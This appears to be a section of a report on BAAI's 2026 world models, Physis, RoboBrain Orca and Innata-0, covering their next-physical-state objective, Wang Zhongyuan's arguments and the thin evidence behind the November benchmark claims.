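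Companies also choose designs for practical reasons, so a design's popularity can't replace a controlled comparison. A team with good language-model software might reasonably choose discrete tokens even if diffusion gave slightly better pictures. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) predicts that hybrids of autoregressive and diffusion methods will dominate in practice, and the systems in the table already show a move in that direction.

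A fair test of Emu3.5's approach would train two sets of models on the same interleaved video, from the same starting point and with the same compute. One set would predict discrete image tokens, and the other would use continuous features and diffusion. Each set would need to be tuned separately, since a learning rate chosen for one loss could hurt the other. Researchers could compare caption loss, people's ratings of the images and errors in planned robot routes at several model sizes. If discrete tokens did worse at small sizes but caught up as the models grew, BAAI would have a good argument for its approach, even though that approach lost the 2024 comparison.

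## BAAI's 2026 world models: Physis-v0.1 and RoboBrain Orca

On 12 June 2026, at its annual conference in Beijing, BAAI announced two models that it presents as the next step after Emu3.5. Physis-v0.1 is meant to be a general model of the physical world, and RoboBrain Orca a "brain" for robots. Both keep Emu's aim of learning from many kinds of data in one model. The main change is that they predict a compressed description of the physical situation, while Emu3.5 predicts the tokens of the next picture or piece of text. It is unclear from BAAI's announcements whether the new models still learn by next-token prediction.

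Press reports of the launch and interviews with BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, describe both designs only in outline. They show what BAAI is trying to build but provide very little evidence of how well it works.

### Next physical state prediction

BAAI calls the new objective next physical state prediction. In physics, a system's state is everything needed to predict what it will do next. A picture usually leaves some of this out. For example, a photo of a cup in mid-air doesn't show whether the cup is rising or falling, or how heavy it is. Emu3.5 can recover some of the missing information from earlier frames in its context, but it still has to predict a whole picture, including details that don't affect the cup's motion, such as the wallpaper pattern.

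A model that predicts states needs three parts, which the following generic formulas describe:

$$s_t = E(o_{\le t}), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t), \qquad \hat{y}_{t+1} = D(\hat{s}_{t+1})$$

The encoder $E$ compresses the observations so far, $o_{\le t}$, into a state $s_t$. The predictor $F$ computes the next state from the current one and an action $a_t$. A decoder $D$ turns the predicted state into an output, and different decoders can turn the same state into a sentence, a picture or a movement. In *专访智源研究院院长王仲远* (Qiu, 2026), an interview with Wang for the business news site 36Kr, Qiu compares the space of states to scratch paper, where the model keeps notes in a private shorthand and uses the same notes to draw the next scene, act, or calculate a position or force.

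How far this is from Emu depends on the loss. If the encoder rounds each state to entries in a codebook, the predictor can use Emu's loss. If a state is a list of continuous numbers, a squared error is a common choice:

$$L_{\text{discrete}} = -\log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_{\le t}, a_{\le t}), \qquad L_{\text{continuous}} = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

With the first loss, next physical state prediction is next-token prediction with a new vocabulary. With the second, it is a different method.

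Either way, the target $s_{t+1}$ comes from the model's own encoder. If the encoder and predictor train together on this loss alone, the encoder can give every situation the same description, which makes the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. Emu3.5 avoids this because its tokenizer learned separately to reconstruct images. A state model needs another way to preserve information, such as decoders that must recover the original data. The launch coverage doesn't explain what BAAI uses.

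### BAAI's four requirements

Wang's four requirements for a world model are more specific than the slogan. The first three examples below come from Qiu's interview, and the last comes from *“北京队”推动AI迈向“物理觉醒”* (Sun, 2026), a *Beijing Daily* report.

| Requirement | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical correctness | Predictions obey the laws of optics, gravity, fluids and motion | Pigs don't fly |
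| Traceable effects of actions | The model connects an action with its result | A falling water bottle has different consequences with and without its cap |
| Consistency over long periods | Things keep changing correctly while out of view | A clock shows the right time when the camera returns to it |
| Generality | One base model serves many purposes | The same model helps a robot serve tea, a car anticipate pedestrians and a laboratory develop drugs |

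The second requirement is close to the narrower definition of a world model as a system that predicts what an action will cause. A model that predicted everything in one factory perfectly would still fail the fourth requirement, which isn't about accuracy.

BAAI hasn't given numbers for the requirements, such as the largest acceptable error or how many minutes count as a long period. In *专访智源王仲远* (Jiemian News, 2026), Wang says he expects the field to converge once a system demonstrates verifiable physics, long-term consistency and causal inference, and also works as a base that developers can fine-tune for different uses. By this standard, the June announcements stated BAAI's goals but didn't show that it had met them.

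### Physis-v0.1

Wang told Dong that BAAI formally started the project in early 2026, so the first version appeared within about six months. Some of the team had worked on multimodal models such as Emu, and others on robotics. BAAI also brought in new researchers, including Chen Boyuan, who at 22 leads its centre for behavioural world models. Wang numbered the model 0.1 because he considers it very early. In June, Leiphone's *2026北京智源大会开幕* (2026) described Physis as still in development.

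According to *从“预测下一个词”到“预测下一个物理状态”* (Guo, 2026), a *Securities Times* report, Physis predicts states in a "physical latent space" instead of pixels or frames. An encoder converts video, depth images, 3D point clouds (sets of measured points on surfaces) and signals from force and touch sensors into these states. The additional sensors could matter because a video of a hand picking up an egg shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press, and a robot needs both.

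TMTPost's *智源王仲远：世界模型是通往物理AGI之桥* says that Physis encodes all these inputs as "physical state tokens". The word "token" doesn't prove that these states are discrete like Emu's tokens, since Reka also uses it for the images that Rho-1 generates by diffusion.

#### The demonstrations

Wang showed journalists some early results. Dong reports that they covered the behaviour of complex physical systems, long-term memory, realistic refraction, and a clock that still showed the correct time after leaving and re-entering view. These results illustrate the first and third requirements, but none of them, as described, tests whether the model predicts the effect of an action.

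Refraction is the bending of light as it passes from one material to another, for example from air into water. A model can learn to draw a straw that looks bent in a glass of water just by seeing many such pictures. To check whether its predictions follow the law, one would have to measure the angles, which satisfy

$$n_1 \sin\theta_1 = n_2 \sin\theta_2$$

where $n$ is about 1 for air and 1.33 for water. A ray that enters water at 45° to the vertical continues at about 32°. Most viewers would accept a picture in which it continued at 25°. A good test would measure the error for several angles and then change the liquid, which should change the result by a known amount.

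The clock is a better demonstration, because the model has to keep track of something it isn't drawing. Wang suggests a version in which water runs into a bottle next to a clock while the camera turns away for 10 or 20 seconds. He says current video generators can produce long clips but don't get this right. One success is still weak evidence for Physis, since a model that always moved the clock forward by ten seconds would pass a ten-second test. A tester could vary the interval and check whether the water level agrees with the clock.

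Guo adds that Physis supports long-range reasoning in more than 50 complex physical scenarios. The report doesn't list the scenarios or give an accuracy for any of them, so the number is better evidence of how many scenarios BAAI has tried than of what the model can do.

BAAI also calls Physis the world's first general world foundation model (CGTN, 2026). Wang told Jiemian News that direct comparison is impossible because the field has no agreed definition of such a model, so nobody can really check the claim.

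#### Intended uses

BAAI wants Physis to serve as a base for industry, robotics, physical simulation and scientific research. CGTN also mentions digital twins, which are computer copies of real systems that let people test changes before making them in the real system. In the Jiemian interview, Wang's examples range from how proteins change shape to industrial manufacturing.

These uses need very different levels of accuracy. A robot that slightly misjudges where a cup will slide can look again and correct its grip, but an engineer simulating a machine part may rely on a single number that isn't checked again before production. Engineers already have simulators that calculate from known equations, often with well-understood errors. To be useful to them, Physis would have to be faster or work where the equations are unknown or the measurements incomplete. Robotics therefore looks like the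 easiest of the four uses to reach, and Wang also expects it to be the largest.

### RoboBrain Orca

Orca is the more specialised model. *第八届北京智源大会召开* (Shen, 2026), a report for *China Science Daily*, calls the June version Orca-v0 and says it can produce language, visual predictions and decisions about actions together. BAAI intends it for robots that work for long periods without help in places such as warehouses and hotels.

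According to *智源悟界RoboBrain Orca发布* (Zhong, 2026), Orca builds one latent representation of the situation from video, images and instructions. It has two ways of learning how this representation changes, which BAAI calls "unconscious" and "conscious" learning.

Unconscious learning uses plain video and is meant to teach the model how the world moves by itself. BAAI compares it to a baby learning by watching. Conscious learning uses events described in words, task instructions, and questions and answers about images. It is meant to teach changes that are less frequent but have a definite meaning.

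Orca might learn smooth motion from a plain video of someone making tea by predicting the state a moment later, with the steam a little higher and the hand closer to the kettle. From the description "she pours the water into the cup", it would learn to go directly from the state before pouring to the state after it, which is the kind of step in which people usually plan.

The second kind resembles Emu3.5's robot training with instructions and keyframes. But Emu3.5 has to generate each keyframe, which is slow, while Orca could in principle pass a predicted state directly to the part that chooses a movement, without generating an image. This might be the new design's greatest advantage for robots, although Zhong gives no figures for Orca's speed.

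#### The training data

Zhong reports 125,000 hours of video and 160 million event annotations. That is less than 2% of the roughly 6.8 million hours of video behind Emu3.5, but the descriptions are very dense. If all the annotations belong to these videos, there is one for every 2.8 seconds:

$$\frac{125{,}000 \times 3{,}600}{160{,}000{,}000} \approx 2.8 \text{ seconds}$$

Software probably wrote most of the annotations, since people would have needed more than 200 working years even at ten seconds per annotation. As with Emu3.5's robot data, any mistakes the software made would pass on to the model. The annotations could still be much better than Emu3.5's transcripts, which don't always match the picture.

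According to Leiphone, the data includes a large amount of egocentric video of interactions, filmed from the point of view of the person doing the task. Such video suits a robot because its camera will also mostly show hands and the objects they hold.

#### Text, images and actions from one representation

Separate decoders convert the shared representation into different forms of output. Zhong says that the text output is particularly good at describing state changes and reasoning about motion, and that the image output shows the predicted result of an interaction in a real scene.

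The most interesting claim is that Orca's representation helps robots generalise even though its pre-training contained no action labels. A developer would add an action decoder and train it on robot recordings that include the movements. This is plausible because the Emu3-based controller UniVLA also improved after a training stage on video without motor commands. To test the claim, researchers could train the same decoder on Orca's representation and on an ordinary vision-language model's, then compare how often the robot succeeds at new tasks. Zhong reports no success rates, and no measurements to support the claim that Orca's abilities improve with more training data.

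Zhong gives the English name of Orca's objective as "Next State Prediction", which is also BAAI's name for what Emu3.5 does. But the next state in Orca is an internal representation, while in Emu3.5 it consists of images and text that people can view.

### Wang's four existing routes and the fifth

Wang explains BAAI's choice by sorting other world models into four groups according to what they centre on. The examples and objections in the table are his, from the interviews with Dong, Qiu and TMTPost.

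| Route | What the model predicts or builds | Examples | Wang's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The next word | Vision-language and vision-language-action models | It learns the world as language describes it, without the physical consequences |
| Pixels | The next video images | OpenAI's Sora, ByteDance's Seedance | It learns appearances, partly from films and science fiction |
| 3D structure | The geometry of a scene | Marble, from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs | Geometry is not a physical state |
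| Visual representations | Compressed visual features | The JEPA models of Yann LeCun | Features may change in ways that physical laws don't |

BAAI's fifth route combines the first and the fourth. Wang told Jiemian News that he agrees most with the fourth, LeCun's JEPA. LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, had told BAAI's 2023 conference that large language models lack planning, reasoning and an understanding of the physical world. According to Wang, JEPA predicts a compressed version of what the model sees instead of drawing every pixel. Physis and Orca also take this approach.

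Wang disagrees with LeCun about language. He accepts that language models have limits, but argues in Qiu's interview that giving up language would mean giving up the physical common sense people have accumulated. He gives the example of someone knocking over a half-full cup of water. A person anticipates which way the water will run and how the material of the floor will affect it. Video could teach which way the water will run, but people have also written millions of sentences from which a model could learn that carpet soaks up water and tiles don't. Language also helps in deciding what to do about the spill.

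This is a good argument for including language, but it doesn't answer Wang's own objection to the fourth route. If visual features can change in ways that don't follow physical laws, so can a latent representation built from video and text. Adding force, depth and touch should make the representation follow those laws more closely, which helps the case for Physis. Orca, as Zhong describes it, learns from video and language, so the objection applies to it almost unchanged.

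The four groups overlap. Emu3.5 predicts words, like the first group, and image tokens that a decoder turns into pixels, like the second. Its tokenizer learned partly from SigLIP's visual features, so it also has something in common with the fourth. The scheme is more useful for explaining what BAAI wants to avoid than for classifying existing models.

Wang told TMTPost that BAAI doesn't yet want to define the fifth route as its own category, because nobody has fully made it work. He told Jiemian News that the bet on latent space may be right or wrong, and that the results should be clear in a couple of years.

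### Huang Tiejun's case for next-token prediction

Huang, BAAI's chairman, had seemed to take the opposite view earlier in 2026. In the Geopolitechs interview, he argued that every intelligent system uses the past to infer the future, and that next-token prediction trains a model to do this. He said BAAI had reached a consensus that the autoregressive approach is "the only universal path" for all kinds of data.

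Taken literally, this conflicts with Wang's slogan. Wang, BAAI's president, calls the move from the next token to the next physical state a change of paradigm, which would mean leaving the next-token path that BAAI's chairman considers the only universal one.

Huang and Wang also judge Emu3.5 differently. Huang says that the model's ability to understand and predict the dynamics of the physical world emerged as parameters, data and computation grew. Wang told Dong that Emu combined only text, images and video, without sound or action, and that it left stronger physical constraints unsolved. BAAI's published tests support Wang's view more than Huang's, since they didn't measure whether the model's predictions came true.

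Huang's and Wang's positions on the method may be compatible, because Huang is talking about how to train a model and Wang about what it should predict. Two projects from outside BAAI show how both could be right. *PhysiX* describes a 4.5-billion-parameter model that encodes physical simulations as discrete tokens and learns by next-token prediction. *PhiZero* describes a "physical language", a compact set of discrete codes for changes in the world, learned from ordinary video. The model first predicts the future as a sequence of these codes, then renders it as video. If Physis's state tokens are discrete in the same way, its training could accurately be called both next-token prediction, as Huang would have it, and next physical state prediction, as Wang would.

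However, discrete states introduce rounding errors, which matter more in physics than in most pictures, and *PhysiX* includes a step to reduce them. If a model rounds speeds to the nearest 0.1 metres per second, it can be wrong by up to 0.05 metres per second, so after 20 seconds the predicted position of a steadily moving object could be off by a metre. This gives BAAI a practical reason to prefer continuous states, and if it uses them with a squared error or diffusion loss, it does disagree with Huang.

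Both men think data is what's missing. Huang points out that training data rarely covers the properties of materials, such as whether a wall is concrete, wood or glass, and he would add molecular measurements and results from scientific experiments. Wang wants more recordings of real interactions, robot movements and sensor readings. He doubts that simulated data can replace them, because simulators are man-made and may not be accurate enough.

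#### Does BAAI continue the Emu method?

Wang describes the new work as both a continuation and an extension. He told TMTPost that BAAI still follows Emu3.5's training idea of compressing text, images and video into one space and training on them together from the start. But the model's predictions no longer have to be words or pictures, which is a bigger change than the one from Emu3 to Emu3.5.

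BAAI still uses next-token prediction in other work. At the same conference, it released Brainμ 1.0, a neuroscience model that turns brain recordings from humans, macaques and mice into tokens. Leiphone describes the model as an extension of next-token prediction to neuroscience, which is in line with Huang's argument.

Work on Emu itself seems to have slowed. Wang told Dong that BAAI had largely finished its multimodal research by early 2026 and would leave the rest to industry. TMTPost lists Emu3.5 among the models BAAI presented in June 2026, eight months after its release. Reports of BAAI's next big event, in November, don't mention a newer Emu.

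### Physis-v1.0-preview and the November tests

BAAI announced Physis-v1.0-preview, a successor to Physis-v0.1, on 24 November 2026. Zhou Jiaqi's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系* (2026) reports that the model has nearly 2 billion parameters and was trained on 1.2 million hours of data covering 9.96 million tasks. NetEase's *智源推出REAL物理AI开放创新平台* (2026) adds that the data consists of about 148 million clips, which works out to an average of about 29 seconds each.

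Emu3.5 is about 17 times larger than the new Physis, so Physis can't be Emu3.5 with extra parts, in the way that Emu3.5 was Qwen3 with a visual vocabulary. BAAI could still have used Emu3.5 to help train it. A small model also suits robots, which have to react quickly. Wang had criticised vision-language-action models for being large and slow.

The performance claims still lack detail. According to Zhou Jiaqi, BAAI said the model ranked first among the models tested on 11 measures, but the article doesn't name the measures or the competitors. NetEase says the model can control a robot hand with 20 degrees of freedom (independent movements) and is reportedly already in use in industry and chipmaking. Neither article says what it does there or how often it succeeds, and neither mentions public weights or a technical report.

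BAAI gave more detail about another new system, Innata-0. It combines an agent, which plans and recovers from errors, with a three-part model: 8 billion parameters for understanding the world, 8 billion for predicting it, and 1 billion for generating movements and touch. Zhou Jiaqi reports that it scored 67.63 on WorldArena 2.0, a test of world prediction, the highest score among open models. Dividing the model this way moves further from Emu's original idea of one network that processes everything the same way, though the article doesn't explain how closely the parts are connected.

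At the same event, BAAI published a ranking of 16 world models based on 1,113 test questions. The test was mainly for video generators, which Wang had said in June were not world models. Kling 4.0 came first with 53.32 points. Closed models averaged 48.7 points and open ones 30.3. BAAI found weaknesses in spatial reasoning, physical laws, and cause and effect. This supports Wang's criticism of video generators, although BAAI designed the test and is developing a competing kind of model. The article gives no score for Physis, so the results don't show that it would do better.

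BAAI's tests on real robots would be more relevant to its own models. Ten models made a total of 5,000 attempts at 50 tasks, and InternVLA-A1.5 came first with 66.56 points. A controller built on Orca or Physis could take the same test, and its result would depend on what the robot did rather than on whether the predicted scene looked right.

Wang also seems to have moved in this direction. After the event, he told reporters not to worry too much about what counts as a true world model, because what matters is successful, reliable and cheap deployment in the physical world. Judging Physis by that standard would require success rates and costs, but the November articles give neither.
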